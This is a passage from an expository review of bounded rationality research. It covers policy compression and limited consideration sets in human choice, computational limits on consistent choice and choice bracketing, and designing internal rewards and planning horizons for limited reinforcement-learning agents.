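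It is also uncertain whether people have a stable limit. The correlation between people's policy complexity in one task and in another was between 0.43 and 0.57. This could be because each person has a fairly constant capacity, or because some people consistently try harder than others. In data from an earlier experiment with 40 people, Lai and Gershman found that the bias grew slightly as people had to remember more images, as would be expected if a fixed capacity had to cover more situations. But the increase was uneven and may have levelled off.

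Lai and Gershman note that earlier researchers used policy compression to explain undermatching, a tendency seen when two options give rewards at different rates. An agent that follows the matching rule and gets 80% of its rewards from one option chooses that option 80% of the time. An agent that undermatches chooses the richer option less often than this. Suppose the left option is richer in half of all periods and the right option in the other half. Choosing the richer option 80% of the time requires a policy complexity of 0.28 bits, so an agent limited to 0.1 bits can choose it at most 68% of the time.

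On this account, undermatching should be worse on the side that is rarely richer, because habit then favours the other side. An agent that was slow to notice which side had become richer would also undermatch, so undermatching alone is not strong evidence for a limit on policy complexity. The studies that Lai and Gershman cite also reused data that others had published, whereas Lai and Gershman designed their own experiments to test the theory.

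### Considering only some of the actions

So far the agent has weighed every available action. A cook deciding what to make for dinner doesn't go through every dish she knows, and the few that come to mind form her consideration set. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, combine a limited consideration set with limited policy complexity. They take a table of rewards for each action in each situation, delete the actions the agent doesn't consider, and compute the best policy over the remaining actions at every level of complexity. The agent could still take the deleted actions, so the loss from leaving them out comes from limited computation rather than a limited action set.

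An agent that uses N actions has a policy complexity of at most log₂ N bits, because an observer cannot learn more than that from seeing one of them. The limit is one bit for two actions and two bits for four. The number of situations sets a similar limit, and the lower of the two applies. (Liu and Gershman's formula uses the higher, which appears to be a slip, since the surrounding text describes the lower.) An agent that considers few actions therefore gains nothing from capacity beyond the limit.

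People tend to think of actions that are good in general, even when they are poor choices in the case at hand. To see when this helps, Liu and Gershman simulated a task with 16 equally likely situations, 32 actions and random rewards. They filled the consideration set in three ways. The first gave every action the same chance of being included, the second favoured actions with a high average reward across situations, and the third favoured the actions that the best unrestricted policy would use most. The third served as a benchmark, because an agent would already need to know that policy to use it.

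Favouring generally good actions came close to the benchmark when the set was small and policy complexity was low. An agent with zero bits of policy complexity should always take the action with the highest average reward, so all that matters is whether the set includes that action. A random set of four of the 32 actions has only a one in eight chance of including it. With more bits, the advantage of favouring generally good actions shrinks, because the agent can use actions that are excellent in one situation and poor in the rest.

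The result also depends on how the agent uses its set of candidate actions. Liu and Gershman tried a statistical method that corrects for how the agent drew its candidates by giving less weight to the likelier ones. This method would reproduce the best unrestricted policy with unlimited samples, but with few samples it cancelled the advantage of thinking of good actions first and did worse than finding the best policy for the actions in the set.

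In these simulations, the agent's more complex policies fell further short of the best unrestricted policy of the same complexity, but the gap grew more slowly when the agent considered more actions. An agent that can attend closely to its situation therefore loses more by leaving actions out than one that mostly follows habit.

### Six images and seven keys

Liu and Gershman then tested these predictions on people. On each trial, a participant saw one of six images and pressed one of seven keys. Six of the keys each suited one image, earning 1 for that image and −0.18 for any other. The seventh, a safe key, always earned 0.2. Liu and Gershman told participants which key suited which image and kept the pairings fixed. After four practice blocks, each participant completed three blocks of 96 trials, with deadlines of 2 seconds, 1 second and half a second in random order. A late answer earned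 −1. Of the 101 people they recruited, Liu and Gershman excluded 26 who missed the deadline on 20 or more trials, which left 75.

These payoffs determine how much an agent loses by considering fewer keys, even if it uses those keys perfectly. With three keys, for example, the best set is the safe key and the keys for two images, which earns (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.2)/6 = 0.47 on average.

| Keys considered | Ceiling in bits | Best choice of keys | Average reward |
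|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Safe key | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | Safe key and one image key | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.58 | Safe key and two image keys | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2 | Four image keys | 0.61 |
| 5 | 2.32 | Five image keys | 0.80 |
| 6 | 2.58 | Six image keys | 1.00 |

The safe key is the best single key, but it is no longer in the best set once the agent considers four. A key that is good in general is therefore worth considering only while the set is small.

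With longer deadlines, people used more keys, had higher policy complexity, pressed the safe key less and earned more. The number of keys a person used in a block correlated with policy complexity at 0.67. Some correlation is inevitable, because the number of keys sets a ceiling on policy complexity. Liu and Gershman therefore checked whether people's complexity was spread evenly below the ceiling, as it would be if they were picking a level at random. It was not spread evenly among people who used two, three, six or seven keys. As the number of keys rose from two to six, people's complexity also tended to be closer to the ceiling.

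Most participants earned nearly as much as the best policy of the same complexity would have. The number of keys they used explained part of the remaining shortfall. According to Liu and Gershman's fitted coefficients, each additional bit of complexity widened the shortfall by about 0.16 for people using two keys and narrowed it by about 0.12 for people using all seven. In theory, an agent that considers all seven keys and uses them as well as its complexity allows has no shortfall to narrow, so some of the people using seven keys must have lost reward for another reason.

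The clearest examples are 13 participants who earned 0.15 or less on average, when pressing the safe key every time would have earned 0.2. They used six or seven keys but had low policy complexity, meaning their choice of key depended little on the image. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people had an unreliable memory of what each key was worth. In their simulations, an agent with random errors in its reward table could do worse by considering more keys. This resembles the poker programs that lost more after gaining extra bet sizes. In both cases, the extra options hurt because the agent had the wrong values for them. Removing the 13 participants did not change the main conclusions.

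One weakness of the experiment is that Liu and Gershman counted the keys people pressed, not the keys they considered. A participant might think of a key on every trial and always reject it. The keys were also in front of the participants, whereas the cook has to think of her dishes. The experiment therefore shows that people use fewer distinct actions when time is short, but it is less informative about how actions come to mind.

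### What bits leave out

An obvious objection is that mutual information measures neither time nor computing steps. Saying whether White can force a win from a given chess position conveys at most one bit, but finding the answer may require an enormous search. Copying out a random 100-digit number conveys 332 bits and requires no calculation. An agent that always bets on the correct value of a particular distant digit of π has a policy complexity of zero, however long it took to find that digit.

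Lai and Gershman accept the distinction, separating policy complexity from the amount of data an agent needs to learn a policy and the number of operations it needs to carry one out. An agent that plans ahead with a model of its surroundings performs more operations than one that relies on stored values, but its policy may be no more complex. The standard algorithm for finding the best compressed policy requires a lot of computation because it repeatedly goes through every action in every situation. Lai and Gershman therefore model people as adjusting their policy a little after each reward. As with bounded optimality, the theory defines the best policy under a given limit but does not account for the computation needed to find it.

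Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, instead start from the steps of a decision, which they treat as gradually ruling options out. If all options are equally likely initially, an elementary computation moves some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, or between two equally likely options. A cost function is any measure that rises with each such step. Many measures qualify, including information cost, and they can rank decisions differently. Suppose two agents each have three options, one with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the other with 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Elementary computations cannot turn either set of probabilities into the other. The first agent's decision has the higher information cost, but the second's has the higher cost if cost is the sum of 1/p² over the options, where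 p is an option's probability.

Gottwald and Braun consider a broad class of cost functions for which making a decision in one go costs at least as much as splitting it into stages, such as choosing a group of options and then an option within the group. Apart from a change of units, information cost is the only function in this class for which splitting never reduces the cost. They suggest that it therefore represents the part of the processing cost that no better procedure can remove. For example, finding one name among 1,024 has an information cost of 10 bits. Halving a sorted list at each step takes about 10 comparisons, while checking an unsorted list one name at a time may take 1,023.

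They also prove that, among agents that make the best trade-off between utility and information cost, one with a larger β does more processing by every one of their cost functions. An agent that can use more bits therefore also does more work by the other measures, though the size of the increase may depend on the measure.

This answers only part of the objection. The 10 bits are a minimum, and the actual number of steps can be a hundred times larger, depending on the procedure. Gottwald and Braun also count only steps that reduce uncertainty about what to choose. If someone spends an hour checking an answer she was already certain to give and then gives it, her probabilities have not changed, so the hour counts as zero bits. Ortega and Braun's argument from physics leaves a similar gap. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes the same amount of information, but the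 energy per bit is different for each. To predict how long an agent will take or how much energy it will use, a researcher has to measure the time or energy per bit separately.

Such a rate may exist for simple tasks. In every task that Lai and Gershman ran, people with higher policy complexity took longer to answer, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. They propose that the brain stores actions in something like a binary code and reads it at a constant speed, so a policy with more bits takes longer to carry out. Liu and Gershman also found slower answers at higher complexity, but the number of keys had little clear effect of its own. Participants in both studies only had to recall which key went with an image, however. A chess player has to work out the move, and the time this takes depends much more on the length of the search than on the number of bits in the move.

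## Why consistent choices can be worse choices

The work of deciding can grow much faster than the number of decisions. Suppose a host is planning a party for three guests. It can be outdoors or indoors, with fish or curry. Two guests will be happy if the party is outdoors or the food is fish. The third will be happy if the party is indoors or the food is curry. If the host decides each matter separately by majority, outdoors and fish each win two to one, and the third guest is unhappy. Serving curry outdoors would have made all three happy.

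Economists call it choice bracketing when people decide related matters separately, or a few at a time, instead of jointly. The host who counts votes on each matter brackets narrowly. To bracket broadly, the host would compare all the combinations, which is easy with two matters because there are only four. With 100 matters there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 40 trillion years. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, argues that almost any agent that tries to maximize expected utility over many related decisions faces the same difficulty, and may serve its goal better by making inconsistent choices.

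### Menus, machines and time

Camara's agent makes n decisions, such as which investment to choose in each of n markets. Each option is a lottery whose payout depends on chance events. Lotteries can depend on the same events, so one investment may pay exactly when another fails. The agent receives a menu that lists the options for each decision and picks one option from each list. It must also be able to choose between any two complete combinations of options.

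A menu is much shorter than the list of combinations it allows. A menu of 30 decisions, each between two lotteries, contains 60 lotteries but allows more than a billion combinations.

A choice rule assigns a choice to every possible menu. Camara calls a rule rational if its choices always maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function. "Consistent" is a better word here, because that function may differ from the agent's goal.

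A rule is tractable if a Turing machine can compute its choices in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any algorithm an ordinary programming language can express. If the time grows with the square of the length, doubling the length quadruples the time. Growth of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of decisions, is too fast to be polynomial because each additional decision doubles the time. The standard is generous, since a rule that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable but would be useless in practice.

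Computer scientists use the same boundary to classify problems. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. "Can the host make at least 80 guests happy?" is in NP, because anyone with a plan can count the happy guests. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. The host's problem, in which each guest has two wishes and needs at least one of them, is called MAX 2-SAT and is NP-hard. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but 88% of the theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll that Camara cites believed they do.

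### Why consistent agents bracket

Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric preferences, for which it makes no difference which decision an outcome comes from. An investor has symmetric preferences if $10 from one asset is as good as $10 from another. The theorem also uses a property called additive separability, which a utility function has if it is a sum of separate terms:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

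For any symmetric utility function that is not additively separable, maximizing expected utility exactly on every menu is NP-hard. So if P and NP differ, an agent with symmetric preferences can be both consistent and tractable only if its choices maximize an additively separable function. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, such an agent can pick the best lottery for each decision separately. Its choices therefore look like narrow bracketing, whatever process produces them. Choosing separately takes 200 evaluations for 100 decisions with two options each.

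This is a severe restriction. If an investor cares only about her total income, her utility is additively separable only if it rises in a straight line with income. She is then risk-neutral, valuing a 50% chance of $100 as much as a certain $50. She can be cautious and still meet the theorem's condition if she is cautious about each asset separately, for example by adding up the square roots of her incomes. But then she values $100 from one asset at 10 and $50 from each of two assets at 14.1, although the total income is the same.

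The proof is a reduction, meaning it turns one problem into another. To turn the three-guest party into a menu, draw one of the guests at random, with equal probability. "Outdoors" becomes a lottery that pays 1 if guest 1 or 2 is drawn, and "indoors" becomes one that pays 1 if guest 3 is drawn. "Fish" and "curry" become lotteries in the same way. Suppose the agent's utility is its highest payout, as it would be for someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. The expected utility of a combination is then the fraction of guests it makes happy, which is 2/3 for outdoors with fish and 1 for outdoors with curry. Writing out such a menu is quick even for a large party. If the agent could always find the best combination in polynomial time, a host could use the agent to solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

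Other utility functions require different lotteries. If utility is the square of the total payout, a guest who gets both wishes contributes 4 and a guest who gets one contributes 1, although both are equally happy. Camara corrects this by dividing each guest's event into three equally likely cases, one for each way of making the guest happy: both wishes, only the first, or only the second. A lottery pays √(2/3) if its option fits the first case and 1 if it fits either of the others. A happy guest then contributes 14/9 on average, whether they get one wish or both, and an unhappy guest contributes 6/9. For some utility functions, the proof instead starts from the problem of making as few guests happy as possible, which is also NP-hard.

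### Location, sunscreen and a winter coat

Preferences over ordinary goods are rarely symmetric, since a coat cannot replace sunscreen. In Camara's example, someone chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. Suppose she values a sunny city at 5 and a snowy one at 4. Sunscreen adds 3 in the sunny city, and a coat adds 2 in the snowy one. Buying either item for the wrong city subtracts 1, because she would pay for it and not use it.

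Her best plan for the sunny city is to buy only sunscreen, which gives a total of 8. Her best plan for the snowy city is to buy only a coat, which gives 6, so she chooses the sunny city. If the shops stopped selling sunscreen, the sunny city would be worth 5, and she would move to the snowy one and buy a coat. Whether she buys a coat therefore depends on whether she can buy sunscreen, even though neither item affects the other's value once she has chosen a city.

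Camara calls the agent's method dynamic choice bracketing. The agent takes its decisions in some order and works out the best choice for each as a function of a few decisions it has not yet reached. In this example, it plans its purchases for each city and then chooses the city. With two cities and 20 products, this takes 80 evaluations, while checking every combination would take about 2.1 million.

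The method is fast only if few enough decisions depend on each other. To measure this, draw a dot for each decision and a line between two dots if the value of an option in one decision depends on the choice in the other, with everything else fixed. In the example, lines join the city to every product but no product to another. Now delete dots, and merge dots that a line joins, until each remaining dot has a line to every other. The largest number of dots that can remain is the Hadwiger number. It is 2 here, however many products there are. (Camara gives 1, but by the paper's own definition two joined dots count as 2.)

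A utility function is Hadwiger separable if its Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of n, the number of decisions. For example, suppose a shopper considers breakfast foods together and fruit together, but ignores any connection between the two groups. If every product in a group affects the others, the Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group. If that group has k products and the shopper either buys or skips each one, checking every combination takes 2ᵏ steps, which is only n steps when k is log₂ n.

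Camara proves that, without symmetry, a consistent and tractable agent must maximize a Hadwiger separable function. Camara also proves that dynamic bracketing can maximize any such function in polynomial time, provided the function is easy to compute. With symmetric preferences, either every pair of dots has a line or none does. If every pair had one, the Hadwiger number would be n, which is far too large for Hadwiger separability. So no pair has a line, which means the function must be additively separable.

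### Two properties out of three

These results restrict the utility function that an agent's choices reveal, which may differ from its internal goal. If the goal is not Hadwiger separable, the agent cannot maximize it exactly in polynomial time, but it can still be consistent by maximizing some easier function. Camara proves that for many goals, the fraction of the best payoff that any consistent and tractable rule can guarantee falls to zero as the number of decisions grows.

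One such goal is the square root of total income. Suppose an investor has 100 decisions to make and there are 102 equally likely events. For each decision, she can take a separate lottery, which pays 1 in one of the first 100 events (a different one for each decision), or a common lottery, which pays 1 in either of the last two. If she brackets narrowly, she takes the common lottery every time because it is twice as likely to pay. She gets 100 in two events and nothing in the rest, so her expected utility is 2 × √100/102, or about 0.20. The best combination is one common lottery and 99 separate ones, which gives an expected utility of (2 + 99)/102, or about 0.99. With 10,000 decisions, narrow bracketing would get about 2% of the best expected utility.

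Dynamic bracketing does not avoid the problem, because a Hadwiger separable function always has a large set of decisions with no lines between them. The proof builds the same kind of menu from those decisions.

A greedy rule does much better. It takes the decisions one at a time, counting what it has already chosen and assuming that all later decisions will pay nothing. The greedy investor takes the common lottery first. For her second decision, another common lottery would add 2 × (√2 − 1)/102, or 0.83/102, while a separate one would add 1/102, so she takes the separate one. She does the same for the remaining decisions and gets the best combination. If the goal has diminishing returns, never falls when an outcome improves, and is easy to compute, the greedy rule gets at least half the best payoff. For an agent that cares only about its highest payout, Camara describes a randomized rule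 that guarantees about 63% of the best payoff.

No utility function rationalizes the greedy rule. Suppose the party now has five guests. Three will be happy with outdoors or fish, one with indoors or curry, and one only with indoors. A greedy host first chooses outdoors, which pleases three guests instead of two. She then chooses curry, which pleases one more. Indoors with fish would have pleased all five, and she would choose it if her only options were that plan and outdoors with curry. But if she were maximizing a utility function that ranked indoors with fish above outdoors with curry, she would never choose outdoors with curry when both were available.

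She could remove this inconsistency by being greedy about complete plans too, comparing them on the first decision and using later decisions only to break ties. Then the slightest advantage in the first decision would outweigh any advantage in later ones, which no continuous utility function allows.

Camara calls the result a choice trilemma. For many goals, a rule can have any two of these properties but not all three: tractability, consistency, and a guaranteed positive fraction of the best payoff. Dynamic bracketing lacks the guarantee, exact maximization is not tractable, and the greedy rule is not consistent. An agent with a consistent and tractable rule can improve on it by also computing the greedy choice and taking whichever of the two serves its goal better. This never does worse than the original rule when the agent picks one option for each decision, and it guarantees at least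 half the best payoff.

The host had the same goal when she chose outdoors with curry and when she rejected it, although an observer who saw both choices might conclude that she has no stable goal. She would have to give up her guarantee to look consistent.

### Worst cases, conjectures and large menus

The theorems apply to rules that cover every possible menu, and they do not restrict how an agent chooses from any particular menu. As Camara notes, an algorithm can store the best choice for any finite list of menus and still be tractable. An agent that meets only a few kinds of menu could therefore be consistent on all of them.

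Hard menus may also be rare. *Tractable Choice*, Camara's 2023 summary of the argument, considers an algorithm that takes one minute on 99% of its inputs and a year on the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and settle for something worse in the remaining 1% of cases. Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but replies that it violates the standard definition of rationality, which requires the best choice every time. On this view, the definition should change. This reply defends the theorem but makes it less significant, because an agent that is consistent 99% of the time is close to what economists usually assume, and the theorem does not establish how often an agent must depart from consistency.

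The failure of bracketing is a worst case too. In the example with 102 events, the common lotteries all pay out together. If every lottery paid independently with the same probabilities, taking the more likely one each time would be best. Independence also makes some hard problems easy. Economists say an investor has constant absolute risk aversion if her attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much she already has. Her utility is not additively separable, so maximizing it is NP-hard when gambles can be related. But if the gambles are independent, her expected utility is a product with one factor for each gamble, so she can decide on each separately without losing anything.

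The first theorem assumes only that P and NP differ. The trilemma assumes the stronger conjecture that no machine can solve a standard NP-hard problem in polynomial time, even with a limited amount of advice prepared in advance for each input length. The theorem about Hadwiger separability assumes the strongest conjecture, that solving the problem takes exponential time even with such advice. Camara does not know whether the two stronger conjectures are necessary. If P equaled NP, the proofs would fail, but agents might be no better off in practice, since a polynomial-time method could still be too slow to use.

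The results describe how computing time grows with the number of decisions, so they do not identify a number at which consistency becomes too hard. Twenty two-option decisions have about a million combinations, which a laptop can check quickly but a person cannot. A polynomial-time limit therefore allows far more computation than an unaided person can do. Some critics object that people are not Turing machines. Camara replies that the results only require that people cannot quickly solve problems that are hard for computers. If someone could, engineers could use her choices to solve those problems.

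Echenique, Golovin and Wierman reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (2011), which studies shoppers who buy goods within a budget. As Camara describes their result, if any utility function can explain a finite set of purchases, then so can one that is tractable to maximize. A finite record of purchases therefore can't show that a consistent shopper must be solving an intractable problem.

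The two results are compatible because Echenique and colleagues ask whether some tractable goal fits a finite record, while Camara asks whether an agent can maximize a given goal on every menu. Camara's agents also choose among lotteries, whereas the shoppers face no risk. Still, the comparison shows that tractability restricts an agent's choice rule much more than it restricts any record of its choices.

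### Bracketing in the laboratory

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of them chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the two combinations directly, everyone chose the better one.

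Experiments of this kind show that people fail to bracket broadly, but they do not test whether people bracket narrowly instead, as Ellis and Freeman (2024) point out in *Revealing choice bracketing*. Their three experiments test both. People chose portfolios of risky assets, divided money between two strangers, or shopped for fictitious goods with known values. Each person made five decisions, each with one or two parts, and only the total across the parts affected the payoff. A narrow bracketer makes the same choice in a part whichever decision it appears in, while a broad bracketer chooses the same total whenever the available totals are the same.

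Researchers can use these tests without knowing a person's preferences, but the tests cannot detect bracketing that doesn't affect her choices. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* proves that researchers cannot tell from a person's choices how she brackets exactly when her preferences are additive, meaning that the value of a total is the sum of the values of its parts.

Depending on the experiment, 40% to 43% of people made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0% to 16% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. A model that permits more choices fits more people by chance, so Ellis and Freeman also classified each person with a method that corrects for this. Narrow bracketing best described 74% of people, broad bracketing 13%, and a mixture of the two 6%. Far fewer than 74% were strictly consistent with narrow bracketing, so many of those classified as narrow bracketers followed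 the model only approximately.

Bracketing can hide what people want. In a 2023 version of the paper, Ellis and Freeman describe a two-part decision. In one part, people divided $16 between two strangers. Narrow bracketers split it almost equally. Broad bracketers gave $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other, which looks unfair, but in the other part they gave the first stranger $0 and the second $12, so each received $14 in total. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers from the two-part decisions.

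None of this shows that computational hardness causes bracketing. Tversky and Kahneman's problem has only four combinations, and Ellis and Freeman's decisions have at most two parts, which people combine by adding. Camara's theorems do not show that such small problems are hard. People may not know how to bracket broadly, may not realize that it gives better results, or may prefer to keep decisions simple.

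In online follow-ups, Ellis and Freeman prompted people to examine both parts before choosing. More people did so, but this had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had looked at enough information to bracket broadly. In the shopping task, a similar share used a calculator to find the payoff of at least one bundle available only by combining the parts. Overlooking the other part therefore cannot explain all narrow bracketing.

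Camara cites other experiments that link bracketing to the complexity of the choice and to cognitive ability. These suggest that mental effort plays some role, but effort can matter even in problems that are easy for a computer. Even if bracketing were linked to computational hardness, that would not show that people handle the hardness well. For a goal such as the square root of total income, the greedy rule guarantees far more than narrow bracketing does.

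## Giving a limited agent a different goal

The designer of a limited artificial agent can sometimes get better results by giving it a goal that differs from the designer's own. Suppose a designer wants a chess program to win as often as possible, but the program can look only a few moves ahead. If it gets a reward only for winning, it cannot tell most opening moves apart, because none of them wins within a few moves. An additional reward for capturing the opponent's queen lets it distinguish more of its moves. The program may then win more games, even though the designer doesn't value capturing queens for its own sake. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) uses a similar example to show why such a difference in goals can be useful.

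### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of an agent's internal goal as an optimization problem. An agent with internal reward R produces a history h, which is everything it observes and does, and the designer scores h with a separate function U. The optimal reward problem is to find

R* = the R in a given set of candidates that maximizes E[U(h)],

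where E averages over the histories that this agent produces with reward R. If the candidates include the designer's own reward, R* cannot score lower than that reward, because the designer could always have picked it. It may score higher if the agent is limited.

Sorg and colleagues define six types of agent to separate the effects of the reward from those of the limits. An agent's "settings" here are everything about it except its reward, such as how far ahead it plans.

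| | Settings the designer prefers | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more to choose from, so it never lowers the score. This gives A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F and B ≤ E. Sorg and colleagues call E boundedly optimal, in a sense close to Russell and Subramanian's, and conjecture that it does strictly better than B in many environments. A better goal would then make up for some of the agent's limits.

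They also conjecture that unlimited agents gain nothing from a changed reward, which would make C and F equally good. (The paper prints "E and F", but its reasoning fits C and F.) Sorg later states this outright. If the unlimited settings include every possible rule for turning histories into actions, C already uses the best rule, and the claim is true by definition. An agent with unlimited planning may still gain from a changed reward, since it may have a poor memory or a wrong model of its surroundings.

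The ordering does not determine whether D is better than B, that is, whether a designer should improve the reward or the settings first. Finding the true B and E is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with an approximate D.

### A bird looking for worms

Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise. The bird learns a model of what its actions do by counting what followed them, and it uses the model to plan.

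The internal reward has two parts, each with an adjustable weight. One is for having just eaten. The other is for taking an action that the bird has not taken recently in the same situation, and equals

1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since it last did so. An action it took on the previous step earns 0, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights by simulating birds with many different combinations.

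In the first experiment, the bird can see where the worm is, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. The most it ever needs is 8. If the worm is beyond its planning depth, every action looks worthless under the designer's reward, so the bird moves at random. With the reward for neglected actions, it instead explores the corridors systematically until the worm is within range.

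Sorg and colleagues tested each reward for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials. The internal reward made no difference at depth 0, because a bird that doesn't plan acts randomly whatever its goal. It also made no difference at depths 8 and 9, because the designer's reward already produced the best behaviour. It helped most at intermediate depths, where it sometimes improved behaviour as much as two or more extra steps of lookahead would have.

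In the second experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees the worm only when they are in the same square. It also treats what it currently observes as a complete description of its situation, so it plans without considering which corridors it has just found empty.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
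| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that wants only worms does far worse than one that moves at random. Suppose it finds a worm on one of its first five visits to the end of the top corridor. Its model then gives a one in five chance of finding a worm there on the next visit. But the next worm is always in another corridor and stays there until the bird eats it, so the bird finds nothing at the top. After 1,000 visits the estimated chance is one in 1,000, but if the bird has never found a worm anywhere else, its model gives the other corridors no chance, so it keeps going back to the top. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. A bird that moves at random doesn't know where the worm is either, but it does better because it leaves the corridor.

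The best internal reward gave a weight of 0.989 to neglected actions and 0.147 to eating. It made returning to the same place less attractive than going somewhere else, though it did not correct the model. The unbounded agent did better still because it kept track of the corridors it had visited since its last meal. It couldn't see the worm from a distance either, so its advantage came from using its past observations better. The internal reward recovered nearly two thirds of the value the first bird lost.

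These figures measure how well the bird serves the designer's objective, not the bird's new internal goal, which is mostly to do things it has not done recently.

### Planning for a shorter future

A designer can also change how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. Reinforcement-learning agents usually multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is less than 1. The planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps and a γ of 0.9 gives 10. Designers often shorten the horizon to save computation. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a shorter horizon can also improve an agent's choices when its model comes from limited data, even if computation is unlimited.

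Suppose an agent can take a payment of 10 now or drill a well. The well works with probability p. If it works, it pays 1 on every later step, and otherwise it pays nothing. The designer's discount factor γ is 0.99, so a working well is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. The agent estimates p from two earlier wells.

If p is really 0.05, drilling is worth about 5, and the agent should take the payment. An agent with the designer's γ wrongly drills if at least one of the two earlier wells worked, because it then estimates p at 0.5 or more. The chance of this is 10%. An agent with a γ of 0.9 values a working well at only 9, so it takes the payment whatever happened to the earlier wells. If p is really 0.5, drilling is worth 49.5, and the agent should drill. The agent with a γ of 0.9 never does, while the agent with the designer's γ wrongly takes the payment only when both earlier wells failed, which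 happens one time in four.

Jiang and colleagues explain the advantage of a short horizon by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. If γ is 0 and every state has a single action with the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be optimal. The number never falls as γ rises. With two actions and ten states, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1, provided the highest reward is not available in every state. An agent choosing among more policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its data.

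They also prove an upper limit on the loss. Let γ* be the designer's discount factor, r the largest possible reward per step, and n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

r(γ* − γ)/((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2r/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2mkN/δ)/(2n)),

for m states, k actions and N policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of neglecting later rewards, and it disappears when γ equals γ*. The second is the cost of errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. Together they suggest a horizon somewhere in between.

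This limit is too loose for choosing a horizon in practice. With ten states, two actions, 20 samples of each action in each state, a γ* of 0.99, a γ of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the limit is at least 171r, although no policy can lose more than 100r. Simulations provide better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions and estimated a model for each. As the horizon grew, the average loss fell and then rose, and the best horizon became longer as the agent got more data.

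The benefit of a shorter horizon depends on the model being inaccurate. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study accurate models, where a shorter horizon can only save computation and may make the plan worse. The loss depends partly on how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, give the example of a system whose recommendations don't affect the outcomes of later ones, so it loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. Their results also suggest that short horizons may be especially useful when an agent cannot observe its full situation. A single horizon may not suit every situation, and *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that sets its horizon for each state according to how inaccurate its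 model is near that state.

### Why an animal might be curious

Singh and colleagues apply the same idea to evolution. Reproductive success replaces the designer's objective, and natural selection the designer's search for a good reward. An animal's internal goals can then include eating, playing and exploring, even if nothing in its brain represents the number of its descendants.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a related argument about human preferences. An agent that fully understood how the world works would have the most descendants if it valued only descendants. Without that understanding, it can have more descendants if it also values intermediate goals such as food and sex. Sorg describes their example of people who stay afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless. People sometimes misidentify snakes, and a mistake can be fatal, so a general fear may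 serve them better than judging each snake separately.

To test whether a taste for play could arise this way, Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry, but only −0.01 if a box was also half open. The agent therefore opened boxes while they were still empty, and had learned how to reach them by the time food appeared. Reward functions that made the agent open boxes even more often did worse, because it didn't stop to eat.

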